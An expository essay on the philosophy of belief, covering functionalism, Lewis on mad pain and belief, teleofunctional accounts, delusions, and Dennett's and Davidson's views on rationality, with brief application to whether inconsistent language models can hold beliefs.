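# Belief, consistency and mechanism: can a system believe something when its behaviour is inconsistent?

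## What is a belief, and what counts as inconsistency?

In philosophy and cognitive science, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. The term doesn't imply doubt, as "I believe so" tends to in everyday English, or something close to faith, as "I believe in it" tends to. People believe that they have heads, that Paris is in France and that the mug is on the desk, mostly without thinking about it. People also cite beliefs, along with desires, to explain one another's behaviour. For example, they might say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it was raining and wanted to stay dry.

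Many philosophers are functionalists about belief, meaning they hold that a state counts as a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. But nobody's beliefs fill this role perfectly. People contradict themselves, overlook plain consequences of what they think, and act against views they sincerely profess. How badly can a system fill the role and still believe something? And if its behaviour leaves the matter open, would examining its inner workings settle it? Philosophers first asked these questions about human beings. The same questions now arise for language models (the systems behind chatbots), which can answer a question differently when it is rephrased.

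### Propositions, and beliefs nobody is thinking about

Most contemporary philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so the English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting a propositional attitude as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. If Nora believes that it is raining, her neighbour fears that it is raining and a farmer hopes that it is raining, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. Because Nora's attitude is to the proposition and not to a particular sentence, she should, other things being equal, agree to any sentence she understands that expresses it. So it looks like a fault when someone's answers vary with the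 wording.

Nora can believe that it is raining without thinking about the rain. While the thought is in her mind, her belief is occurrent. When she turns to her tax return, it becomes a standing belief (many authors say "dispositional"), and she keeps it much as a runner who can do a six-minute mile keeps that ability while asleep. At any moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing ones. This makes some inconsistency easier to understand, since a person can hold two conflicting standing beliefs for years without ever thinking of both at once.

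### The four-clause role

Functionalists often endorse the general idea without spelling out which causes and effects they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief collects four rough generalisations that recur in their work. For Nora and the rain they come out like this:

1. Inference. Reflecting on propositions from which P plainly follows typically causes the belief that P, so long as the thinker believes them and has no prior commitment to P's being false. Nora hears drumming on the skylight, knows that only rain makes that noise, and concludes that it is raining.
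2. Perception. Attending to the perceptible features of something, in good conditions, typically causes the belief that it has those features. Nora looks out of the window and sees the rain.
3. Action. Believing that doing A would lead to E, together with a desire for E and no overriding contrary desire, typically causes an intention to do A. Nora wants to stay dry on her walk and thinks an umbrella would keep her dry, so she means to take one.
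4. Assertion. Believing that P, in conditions that favour sincerity, typically leads to saying that P. Her flatmate asks about the weather, and Nora says that it is raining.

Strictly speaking, the action clause concerns a belief about means, that the umbrella would keep her dry, and the belief about the rain matters because it supports that one. Beliefs guide action together with other beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it's going to rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain.

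People like Gene were a serious problem for the logical behaviourists, who tried to translate each statement about the mind into a statement about behaviour. No behaviour goes with the belief about rain taken alone. To say what the believer will do, one has to mention her desires, and a desire is another mental state in need of a definition. Functionalists get out of the circle by defining the whole set of states at once. The method is David Lewis's, from 1972, and builds on a technique of Frank Ramsey's: write down a theory of how the states interact, then replace every mental word in it with a variable. A toy version for Nora would be:

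∃x ∃y ∃z (rain in plain view typically causes x, and x together with y typically causes z, and z typically causes taking an umbrella)

Here x is her belief that it is raining, y her desire to stay dry and z her intention, but the formula uses none of those words and requires only that there be three states connected in this way. A real theory would need many more clauses, enough that only one set of states in a person could fit. Anything whose states interact as the full theory describes has the beliefs and desires in question.

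Each clause describes only what a believer typically does under certain conditions. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet is not a counterexample to the assertion clause, because conditions did not favour sincerity. A single failure to infer, act or speak up is therefore very weak evidence that someone lacks a belief. But none of the clauses specifies how many failures a belief can survive when there is no such excuse.

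Inference and perception are causes of belief, and action and assertion are its effects. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a slightly different division, into input conditions, output conditions and conditions on how beliefs interact with other mental states.) The distinction between causes and effects matters because theorists disagree about whether both belong in the definition. Suppose a knock on the head leaves Nora convinced that it is raining, on a dry day and with no evidence. She fetches her umbrella and warns her flatmate. Someone who defines belief by its effects will say that she believes it is raining, while someone who also requires the right sort of causes has at least a reason to hesitate.

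Functionalists also disagree about which theory should define the role of belief. Analytic functionalists take the role from common-sense truths about belief. Psychofunctionalists take it from the best scientific psychology, which may include details that nobody could learn by reflection alone. The choice can affect what counts as a believer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this point to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. On its account, a functionalism that looks only at behavioural and cognitive dispositions implies that these agents can have beliefs, but a psychofunctionalist may deny this because the theory describes human cognition and the agents' internal workings are so different from ours.

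### Role and realizer

Philosophers call whatever fills the role of a belief in a given system the realizer. The usual comparison is with a hard drive, which might be plastic or steel and might use magnetic tape or lasers, but is a hard drive because of how it interacts with the rest of the computer. In Nora, the realizer is presumably some state of her neurons. In an alien it could be something else entirely, and most functionalists consider it a strength of their view that she and the alien could still hold the same belief about the weather.

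Functionalists disagree more about whether the belief is the role or the realizer. Role functionalists identify believing that it is raining with being in some state that plays the role, so Nora and the alien are in the same mental state. Realizer functionalists identify the belief with the particular state that plays the role in each creature, so the two have different states that do the same job. The realizer version is attractive because it makes it easier to see how beliefs cause behaviour. If a neural event suffices to explain why Nora's hand goes to the umbrella stand, it's hard to see what the more abstract property of having some state with that role could contribute causally. The drawback is that creatures who behave and reason alike no longer have the same mental states in the straightforward sense that drew many people to functionalism.

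### Three families of theory

Functionalism leaves open how much a system needs on the inside, and here the main theories of belief part ways.

Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an inner representation with that content and uses it in a belief-like way. On this view, Nora believes that it is raining because something in her head means that it is raining and is available for reasoning and planning. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, took these representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". Others think they are more like maps.

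Dispositionalists hold that believing something means having a suitable pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates the view with Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and settles in the United States as a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what goes on inside his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points. Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading dispositionalist, compares believing to having a personality trait. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), he grants that internal structures help explain why an extravert behaves as she does, but sees no need to define extraversion by an inner switch set to "E".

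Interpretationists, most prominently Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has the beliefs that best make sense of and predict its behaviour. For example, if Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on food, the belief that a hurricane may be coming would explain both actions. Dennett calls predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs the "intentional stance". Both philosophers accept that, on this view, there may be no fact about which of two incompatible interpretations is right if they do equally well.

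A functionalist can belong to any of these families. The representationalist's phrase "in a belief-like way" points to a functional role. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the representationalist as requiring a state that carries information, has content one can assess, can have effects and plays a certain role in the system. The representationalist therefore accepts the functionalist's role and adds a requirement about what fills it. A dispositionalist can be a functionalist who defines belief only by its effects. An interpretationist can treat the states in the functional theory as posits of the interpretation, without expecting to find each one in the brain.

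Neither dispositionalism nor representationalism fits perfectly within functionalism. Gilbert Ryle, whose work influenced modern dispositionalism, did not think dispositions cause their manifestations, so his view is not a causal version of functionalism. Some representationalists think that what a state represents depends partly on what evolution or learning selected it to do, so two states with the same causes and effects today could represent different things. Still, knowing that someone is a functionalist is not enough to predict what they will say about an inconsistent believer.

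### Two claims that go by the name "mechanistic"

People use "mechanistic" in this debate for two different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

On a mechanistic account of belief, whether a system believes something depends on how its behaviour comes about, so two systems with the same pattern of behaviour might differ in what they believe. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) describes Schwitzgebel's distinction between "deep" accounts, which identify having a belief with having some feature that causes the surface pattern, and "superficial" accounts, which identify it with the pattern itself. Schwitzgebel defends a superficial account in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He imagines a creature of solid balsa wood that, impossibly, always behaves just like someone who finds plaid dungarees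 hideous. On a purely behavioural superficialism, this is enough for the creature to believe that they are hideous. Schwitzgebel's own account includes more than behaviour in the surface pattern, such as conscious experience and dispositions to draw inferences, so for him a creature with no experience would be a borderline believer at best. But he too leaves neurons and low-level architecture out of the definition of belief.

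The other claim is that once we have a complete mechanistic explanation of what a system does, appealing to belief adds nothing. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by its parts, their operations and their organisation. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls this claim the architectural redundancy argument. People often use it to dismiss language models as "just" predicting the next word. Shevlin's reply draws on the cognitive scientist David Marr, who separated the purpose of a process, the procedure that achieves it, and the physical material that carries the procedure out. For example, the skin's sense of temperature monitors whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. It does so by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and nerves carry the signals to the brain. All three descriptions are correct, and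 none makes the others redundant. The example shows that a lower-level explanation doesn't automatically replace a higher-level one, but it doesn't show that belief in particular has a place among the explanations, and Shevlin doesn't claim that it does.

Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the other. Fodor held that inner representations are essential to belief and that they are why everyday explanations in terms of belief are so successful. Schwitzgebel denies that inner architecture makes a state a belief, but agrees that brains and cognitive architectures produce the patterns that do make it one. Most functionalists accept that there are mechanisms, since a functional role has no effects unless something realizes it. They disagree about whether examining a system's mechanism can only show how a believer manages to believe, or can also show that an apparent believer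 never was one.

### Five ways of falling short

In the strict, logical sense, a set of beliefs is consistent when all its members could be true together. Coherence is broader and concerns how well beliefs, degrees of confidence and actions fit together. A charge of inconsistency can mean any of the five things below, and only the first has to involve contradictory beliefs.

The simplest inconsistency is between two contradictory beliefs. A man might believe that his dentist's appointment is on Tuesday, because his diary says so, and also that it is not on Tuesday, because he remembers moving it. A set of beliefs can also be inconsistent when no member is the negation of another, as when someone believes P, believes that if P then Q, and believes not-Q. Whether anyone can hold two contradictory beliefs at once depends on the theory of belief. Representationalists can allow it, because they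 think a mind can store both "P" and "not-P". Schwitzgebel holds that nobody can have the full dispositional profiles of both beliefs at once, just as nobody can be both a thorough extravert and a thorough introvert.

People can also miss consequences of what they believe. Ines believes that her train leaves at nine, that it is now half past eight and that the station is forty minutes away, but she is calmly making breakfast and hasn't concluded that she will miss the train. Her beliefs would contradict one another only if she also believed that she would catch it. For a functionalist, she has failed to draw a conclusion that people with her beliefs typically draw. Normativists, who hold that belief is by its nature subject to standards, make the stronger claim that she *should* draw it. People may also believe a consequence tacitly, without having considered it. Most people never think about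 whether there are fewer than 23 planets, but they can infer that there are so quickly from their belief that there are eight that many philosophers credit them with already believing it. Quickness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between a consequence that someone tacitly believes and one that she has missed.

Incoherent probabilities are inconsistencies in how confident a person is. Philosophers measure a person's degree of belief, or credence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and often tie it to the most she would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Credences in P and in not-P should add up to 1. Suppose Tom has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. His credences are incoherent, and by that measure he would pay 0.60 for a bet on each, or 1.20 in all. Exactly one of the bets will return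 1, so he will lose 0.20 whether or not it rains. But Tom need not believe both that it will rain and that it won't, because with a credence of only 0.6 in each he may well believe neither.

High credence may also not be enough for belief. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, a sensible person has a credence of 0.9999 that any given ticket will lose, and her credences are coherent. If 0.9999 were enough for belief, she would believe of every ticket that it will lose while also believing that one of them will win, and those beliefs can't all be true. Some philosophers conclude that she doesn't believe a given ticket will lose, but only thinks it extremely likely.

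Answers can also change with the wording of a question. Schwitzgebel mentions a person who would say that a road runs north–south if asked in one way, and east–west if asked in another. A representationalist may suspect that she has two stored representations and that each question retrieves a different one. This is possible, but so are more ordinary explanations. She may have no settled view and work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. She may have taken the two questions to be about different stretches of road, in which case her answers express different propositions and need not conflict. Or she may have changed her mind between the questions, in which case she did not hold both beliefs at once.

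Last, actions can conflict with avowals. Schwitzgebel's example is a man who says with feeling that women and men are intellectually equal and would defend the claim in a debate, yet is surprised when a woman makes an intelligent remark at a meeting. One could say that he has two contradictory beliefs, or that his surprise comes from a habit or an association that falls short of belief. In similar cases, one could say that the avowal was never sincere. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel treats even sincere cases as "in-between" ones, where it is neither quite right to ascribe the belief nor quite right to withhold it.

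This last kind of conflict is hard to distinguish from a change of answer when a language model only converses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that such a model has no firm distinction between acting and talking, so when it asserts one thing and then the contrary, it has no separate behaviour that would show which assertion it holds to. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the distinction by dividing a model's response into reasoning and a final decision, and counting the decision as the action. This gives experimenters something to measure, though the action is still text.

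## Can a state be a belief when it fails to do what beliefs normally do?

David Lewis, who gave the functional definition of belief its standard form, allowed that a state can be a belief even when it fails to do some of what beliefs normally do. He made separate allowances for mistakes in our theory of belief and for unusual believers. Without such allowances, defining a belief as whatever arises from evidence, supports inference, guides action and is expressed in speech would seem to exclude any state that never guides action.

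### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a detective story. The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names before, but the story gives each one a part. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. These identities follow from how the detective used the names, so nobody has to make a separate decision to accept them.

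Lewis suggests treating "belief", "desire" and "pain" as names of this sort, with common-sense psychology as the story:

1. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect one another. They have to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does.
2. Join them into one long sentence, T[t₁ … tₙ], where the t's are the mental terms. Swapping these for variables, as in the toy formula about Nora, gives the theory's Ramsey sentence: ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁ … xₙ].
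3. Define the mental terms as naming whatever fits: ⟨t₁ … tₙ⟩ = the ⟨x₁ … xₙ⟩ such that T[x₁ … xₙ].

There are as many possible beliefs as there are propositions, but Lewis does not need a separate term for each. He treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. One variable can therefore stand for belief, and the platitudes about belief generalise over propositions.

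As it stands, one false platitude would wreck the definition. Nothing would fit T, and it would follow that nobody believes anything. Lewis therefore recommends a looser sentence, which is true so long as most of the platitudes are. If the theory consisted only of the four clauses about inference, perception, action and assertion, and "most" meant at least three, the sentence would be:

M[x, y, z] = (Inference & Perception & Action) or (Inference & Perception & Assertion) or (Inference & Action & Assertion) or (Perception & Action & Assertion)

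⟨belief, desire, intention⟩ = the ⟨x, y, z⟩ such that M[x, y, z]

Lewis also accepts an imperfect fit. A detective who says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37, has still told us about Y. The terms name whatever fits best, provided that a single candidate fits best and that it fits well enough, though Lewis doesn't say how close the fit must be.

Suppose a dog chases a rabbit to a place where the path splits three ways. It sniffs at two of the branches, finds nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing. People usually credit this ancient story to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. Does the dog believe that the rabbit took the third branch? Assume that states of this kind work the same way in dogs generally. The inference clause holds, since the dog got there by elimination. The perception clause holds because dogs also get into such states by seeing or smelling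 where a rabbit is. The action clause holds, since the dog wants the rabbit and takes the path. But the assertion clause fails, because dogs don't assert anything. Under a definition that required all four clauses, no dog would have beliefs, but this dog's state satisfies the first alternative in the looser definition. If the dog wasn't reasoning and just ran down whichever branch was left, only the perception and action clauses hold, and its state fails the looser definition too.

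Counting clauses is crude because it gives assertion as much weight as action, which many functionalists wouldn't do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Loar, one of the few to spell out the role, emphasised perception and action over the other two. There's also a limit to how far anyone can loosen the definition. A looser definition fits more states, and when two fit equally well, the phrase "the state that fits" no longer refers to anything.

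### Mad pain and mad belief

The looser sentence helps when a platitude is false of a whole population, but much less with a single person whose state does almost nothing it should. Lewis took up that problem in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). His madman feels pain, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. The pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to get rid of it. Lewis's Martian reacts to injury just as we do, but his inner state is the inflation of cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted a theory on which both could be in pain. A functionalism that considers each person separately excludes the madman, and a theory that equates pain with a human brain state excludes the Martian.

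Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out Lewis's solution in two steps. A state is pain *for a population* if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects in the pain role whenever a member of the population is in it. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that plays the pain role in most human beings, so he is in pain. Lewis can say this because he is a realizer functionalist, who identifies pain with the state that plays the role, and that state can occur in someone without playing the role in him.

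Lewis himself extends the point to belief in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). He imagines a man, Karl, who might believe himself a fool even though nobody who studied Karl alone would say so. It is enough that Karl is in the state that amounts to that belief in people generally. Lewis compares him to a defective pocket calculator, one of a mass-produced model, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what that state does in the machine. In one calculator, a manufacturing defect prevents the state from doing this. Lewis thinks we would still say that this calculator has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, and that we would be right.

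On this view, a belief can fail *entirely* to play its normal role in a given person. But such failures have to be exceptional, because if the state failed in this way in most people, it would have no normal role to fall short of.

### Which population?

Suppose that a rare head injury leaves Karl and fifty other people in the state that is normally the belief that one is a fool, but that in all of them it leads to boasting and wild self-confidence. If we go by what the state normally does in humankind, Karl believes that he's a fool, but if we go by what it does in the other patients, he looks more like someone who believes he's a genius. Lewis offers four considerations for choosing which population to go by: it should be us, since the word is ours; it should include the individual; the individual shouldn't be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Here they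 favour humankind, which meets all of them except the third.

The criteria don't always settle which population to compare someone with. Alward considers a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate for the wrong reasons and with the wrong effects. Three populations each meet two of the criteria: Martians (he is one, and they are a species), humans (they are us, and a species) and mad Martians (he is one, and he isn't exceptional among them). Alward argues that giving the criteria different weights doesn't help, because different cases need opposite weights. "It is us" has to outweigh "he isn't exceptional" if we are to compare the human madman with humankind and not with some wider genus in which his reactions are normal, but the the order has to be reversed if we are to compare an intelligent robot with robots of the same design and not with humans. Lewis had conceded that hard cases might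 have no answer, and that Karl's beliefs would then be indeterminate.

Another objection is that what Karl believes shouldn't depend on other people at all. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, points out that on Lewis's criteria a madman in pain might end his pain by killing everyone who isn't mad. If his state plays the role of hunger in the few who remain, he is now hungry instead. Karl could presumably stop believing that he's a fool in the same way, with no change inside his head. In fact Lewis's populations include past and future people, and even people who might have existed, so the killings wouldn't end the pain. But Karl's beliefs would still depend on the inner workings of people he has never met. Lewis admitted that the intuition against this was strong, and called his view a compromise.

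Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, imagines six mice with five neurons each. Three have mostly a-type neurons and behave one way, and three have mostly b-type neurons and behave another. It seems natural to say that the first three are in mental state A and the others in mental state B. But if a role allows one exception, it is equally acceptable to swap a mouse from each group, so that each group contains one "mad" mouse. Any mouse could be the one that moves, so there is no fact about which state any of them is in. The swap is even easier with billions of people, because moving one person makes no difference to what is typical. If Elliott is right, everyone's beliefs are indeterminate, not just Karl's.

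Elliott thinks this is a fault in the details, not a reason to give up functionalism. The obvious repair is to prefer whichever grouping leaves the fewest exceptions, but that rules out madmen, the cases populations were introduced to account for. Preferring natural groupings, such as "mostly a-type neurons", works better, but only if human brains are similar enough, and they may not be, since brains can reorganise themselves after injury. Elliott also suggests exploring the idea that a state might have the *function* of playing a role, which isn't the same as usually playing it.

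### What a state is for

A heart that doesn't pump blood is still a heart. In *Delusions as Malfunctioning Beliefs*, Miyazono holds that a belief that fails to do what beliefs normally do is likewise still a belief, but a malfunctioning one. The idea draws on Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who explain mental representation by what a state is supposed to do, as determined by its history. Roughly, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and this led to more hearts. Millikan calls this kind of function a proper function.

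Dretske's best-known example is a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points downwards as well as north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would poison it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dretske's account, an organism represents that P when it has a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if P, and the subsystem is in that state. If a northern bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, its magnets lead it up towards the oxygen. They still have the function of indicating safe water but now perform it badly, so the bacterium gets things wrong. Dretske doesn't credit bacteria with beliefs, which on his view require a set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

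A state's proper function is usually also its typical role, but not always. Millikan points out that the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though almost none of them ever do. A state could therefore have the function of guiding action even if it hardly ever did so. Suppose that a toxin in the water permanently cut off everybody's beliefs from their actions. After enough generations this failure would be typical, and Lewis would have to say that the states had stopped being beliefs. A defender of proper functions could say that nearly everyone's beliefs were malfunctioning, at least until they evolved a new function.

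The argument has a gap, however, because Millikan's and Dretske's accounts are mainly about what a state represents, and a desire or a daydream can represent rain just as a belief can. To show that beliefs can malfunction, the argument also needs the claim that a state is a belief because of its function. Miyazono makes this claim and calls the resulting view teleo-attitude functionalism.

### The duplicate without a history

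Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, its molecules form an exact copy of Nora, who in the last section saw rain and reached for her umbrella. The copy looks at the sky, says that it's raining and goes to find an umbrella. She has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection or learning, none of her states has a function, and she believes nothing. Donald Davidson published the most famous version of the story, with a "Swampman" in place of Nora, in 1987.

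Millikan accepts the conclusion. She had already written in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because its history would be wrong. Biologists often classify by history too. An anonymous commenter on Schwitzgebel's post gives the example of a mutant cub, born to grizzlies, with the exact constitution of a polar bear. It isn't a polar bear, because its parents were grizzlies. Perhaps "belief" is defined by history in the same way. But people mostly use "belief" to explain what someone does, and whatever explains Nora's trip to the umbrella stand seems to explain her double's equally well, without any reference to history.

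Other defenders, including David Papineau, reply that their theory describes what belief is, not everything people can imagine calling a belief. Similarly, water is H₂O, even if someone can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else. This reply makes the theory harder to refute with imagined cases like Swampman, but less useful for judging real systems with unusual pasts.

On an account that emphasises learning, the double may lack beliefs only at first. She begins to learn as soon as she exists, and if one of her states keeps leading her to take an umbrella because doing so has kept her dry, that state starts to acquire a function. She might then have some beliefs by the end of the week. Lewis can credit her with beliefs at once, since her states already do what such states do in people built like her. One could also say that either a typical role or a proper function is enough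 to make a state a belief. This would count states of both the madman and the double as beliefs, but it would have to explain why two such different conditions each make a state a belief.

### Delusion

Psychiatry provides real examples of states that don't do everything beliefs normally do. Its standard diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines a delusion as a false belief that someone firmly holds despite obvious evidence to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. But many delusions don't seem to behave like beliefs. People with Capgras syndrome say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a spouse or parent. Often they don't search for the missing person or call the police, though most people would if they really thought this had happened.

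Miyazono quotes William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran's report on DS, a thirty-year-old Brazilian man who had been in a coma for three weeks after a traffic accident. He recovered remarkably well over the following year and showed no sign of dementia, but he took his father for an impostor and, less firmly, his mother too. He told the doctors that the man looked exactly like his father and was "a nice guy", but wasn't his father. The assertion clause plainly holds for DS. His friendliness is harder to reconcile with the action clause, although one remark is weak evidence, and someone could have reasons to stay polite to an impostor.

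Some delusions do affect behaviour. Psychiatrists have described Capgras patients who attacked the supposed impostor. Miyazono also cites Lawrence, a clerical officer who thought that evil forces were threatening him and that his food was poisoned. His delusions preoccupied him for days at a time, and some of these episodes ended in compulsory admission to hospital, though he held down a full-time job between them. Another patient, a 65-year-old woman with sudden paralysis on her left side, denied that her left hand was hers, but she reasoned well until she got close to the delusion. She agreed that the shoulder was hers, and inferred that the arm and elbow must be too, since they were joined to it. But she became evasive about the forearm, and couldn't explain how her rings came to be on someone else's fingers.

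Lisa Bortolotti holds that delusions are beliefs, and that they are not so unlike other beliefs. She argues that ordinary beliefs are often badly supported, poorly connected to one another and slow to affect behaviour, yet nobody concludes that they aren't beliefs. Cases like Lawrence's support her view, since his delusion did affect what he did. The action clause supports it too, because it predicts action only when someone has the right desires and no stronger contrary ones. A Capgras patient might not act on his delusion because he is frightened, apathetic or quite sure that the police would laugh at him. But the more of these excuses a case requires, the less the belief explains what the patient does.

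Gregory Currie thinks that at least many delusions are imaginings that the patient mistakes for beliefs. This explains patients' inaction, because people who imagine that their father is an impostor don't normally ring the police. It also explains why the delusion has so little effect on the patient's other thoughts. It explains violence less well, since people don't usually attack relatives over something they have only imagined. Currie can reply that a patient who believes that he believes something will sometimes act accordingly, but then the mistaken second-order belief explains much of what an ordinary belief would have explained.

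Andy Egan concludes that some delusions lie between belief and imagination and play part of the role of each. This fits the mixed evidence better than classifying them as simply one or the other. Egan suggests a distinct type of attitude, whereas Schwitzgebel's in-between believing is a borderline case of an ordinary one. The risk is that the new category merely restates the symptoms. It would explain something only if it helped us predict which belief-like effects a delusion will have and which it will lack.

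According to Miyazono, these views share an assumption that if delusions don't play the role of belief, they can't be beliefs. Bortolotti argues that delusions do play that role and so can be beliefs, while Currie and Egan conclude that they aren't beliefs because they don't play it. Miyazono agrees that delusions fail to play the role but still counts them as beliefs, because a malfunctioning belief is still a belief. This view is also attractive because it explains why delusions are pathological. For this, Miyazono combines it with Jerome Wakefield's theory that a disorder is a harmful failure of some mechanism to perform its natural function.

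Lewis's view could allow the same combination, although Miyazono's introduction lists him among the functionalists who rule it out. On Lewis's view, DS believes that his father is an impostor if he is in the state that would play the role of that belief in most people. But if the relevant population were people with Capgras syndrome, and most of them did nothing about the supposed impostor, DS might not count as having the belief. Appealing to proper functions has an advantage here, because it doesn't require choosing a reference group of patients.

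However, we can't tell from either theory which kind of state has gone wrong. A delusion could be a belief that fails to guide action or an imagining that the patient fails to recognise as one, and a defender of Currie could call the second a malfunction too. Surgeons can recognise a stopped heart by its location and appearance, but the best evidence of what kind of state a delusion is probably comes from how it arose. On the two-factor theory of Capgras syndrome, brain damage removes the feeling of familiarity that normally comes with seeing a parent's face, and a second fault stops the patient from rejecting the resulting idea that the parent is an impostor. Miyazono's diagnosis looks right if the second fault is in whatever normally checks new beliefs against the evidence, while Currie's looks right if it is in whatever normally lets people distinguish what they believe from what they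 have only imagined.

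## Does attributing beliefs presuppose rationality?

Lewis and Miyazono explain how a single state can fail to play its role and still be a belief, but neither theory settles how much of a person's thinking could go wrong at once. Some philosophers think there is a limit, because attributing beliefs to a system requires assuming that it is at least mostly rational. If they are right, a sufficiently irrational system has no beliefs.

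### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways a chess player could predict a computer opponent's next move. She could take the physical stance and work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. This would be hopelessly laborious, and people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a flooded computer won't work. She could take the design stance, relying on how the program is meant to run and assuming that every part does its job. Or she could take the intentional stance. Ignoring the circuits and the program, she would treat the computer as having information about the board and the goal of winning, and ask what its best move would be.

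Suppose she has left her queen where a pawn can take it for nothing. From the intentional stance, she will expect to lose it. But if she has read the program and knows that it never considers captures by pawns, she can predict from the design stance that the queen is safe. And if the processor has overheated, she needs the physical stance to predict what will happen. The intentional stance therefore assumes that the computer is working as designed and that its design is good.

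Dennett thinks that attributing beliefs is useless unless we also assume some rationality. If a mouse can see a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right, we predict that it will go right. We credit it with believing that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left. But we also have to assume that it puts these two beliefs together. If it might not, we can't rule out its doing something "utterly stupid", and the beliefs don't help us predict what it will do.

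He doesn't claim that any real system is perfectly rational. He imagines a creature that reliably uses modus ponens (the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q) on some subjects but not on others. We could describe it by listing a separate rule for each subject on which it reasons well. But each added rule makes prediction more cumbersome, and eventually we are predicting from the creature's design instead of assuming that it is rational.

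Dennett is stricter about a man who sincerely contradicts himself. We can either insist that the man is rational and deny that he means what he says, or take his word and attribute an irrational set of beliefs to him. Dennett finds neither position stable, because intentional explanation "cannot be accommodated either to breakdown or to less than optimal design". To predict what the man will do next, we have to fall back on the design stance or the physical stance.

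### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson reached a related view by asking how anyone could interpret a speaker from scratch. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but a yawl's rear mast is set further back. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. To work out what he believes, you need to know what he means, and vice versa.

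Davidson's answer is the principle of charity. You assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, by your own standards, and interpret his words accordingly. If your companion has a clear view of the mast and describes the rest of the rigging accurately, he probably uses the word differently from you.

Davidson thought that interpreters can't do without charity, because a false belief has to be *about* something. Someone who is wrong about where a boat's mast is can still be thinking about the boat. But if he also thinks that it has hooves, eats grass and gives milk, it's no longer clear that he is thinking about the boat. This is a good argument that most of a believer's beliefs must fit together, but not that all of them must.

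Interpreters may also prefer to see people as rational simply because this makes their behaviour easier to predict. If a woman is standing under a tree in a downpour, we could say that she wants to stay dry, or that she wants to get wet and is irrationally staying where she won't. The first interpretation predicts that she will accept an umbrella and leave when the rain stops, while the second gives us no idea what she will do. We would prefer the first in any science, without a special principle about rationality. By the same reasoning, a specific hypothesis about *how* someone is irrational could be better than assuming that they are rational.

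### Wrong change

Stich (2011) gives a simple case of this kind in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981. He imagines a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we look for something the person didn't know, or for some other goal, before we question his rationality. On that view, we should first suspect that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is trying to cheat. But Stich would first think that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, as surely most people would.

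A defender of Dennett could reply that "bad at sums" is a description from the design stance, since it concerns how well the boy calculates. This is fair, but we still say the boy believes that he has sold a glass of lemonade, that he owes his customer some change, and that he has handed over the right amount. So we use the design stance for one step in his thinking and the intentional stance for the rest.

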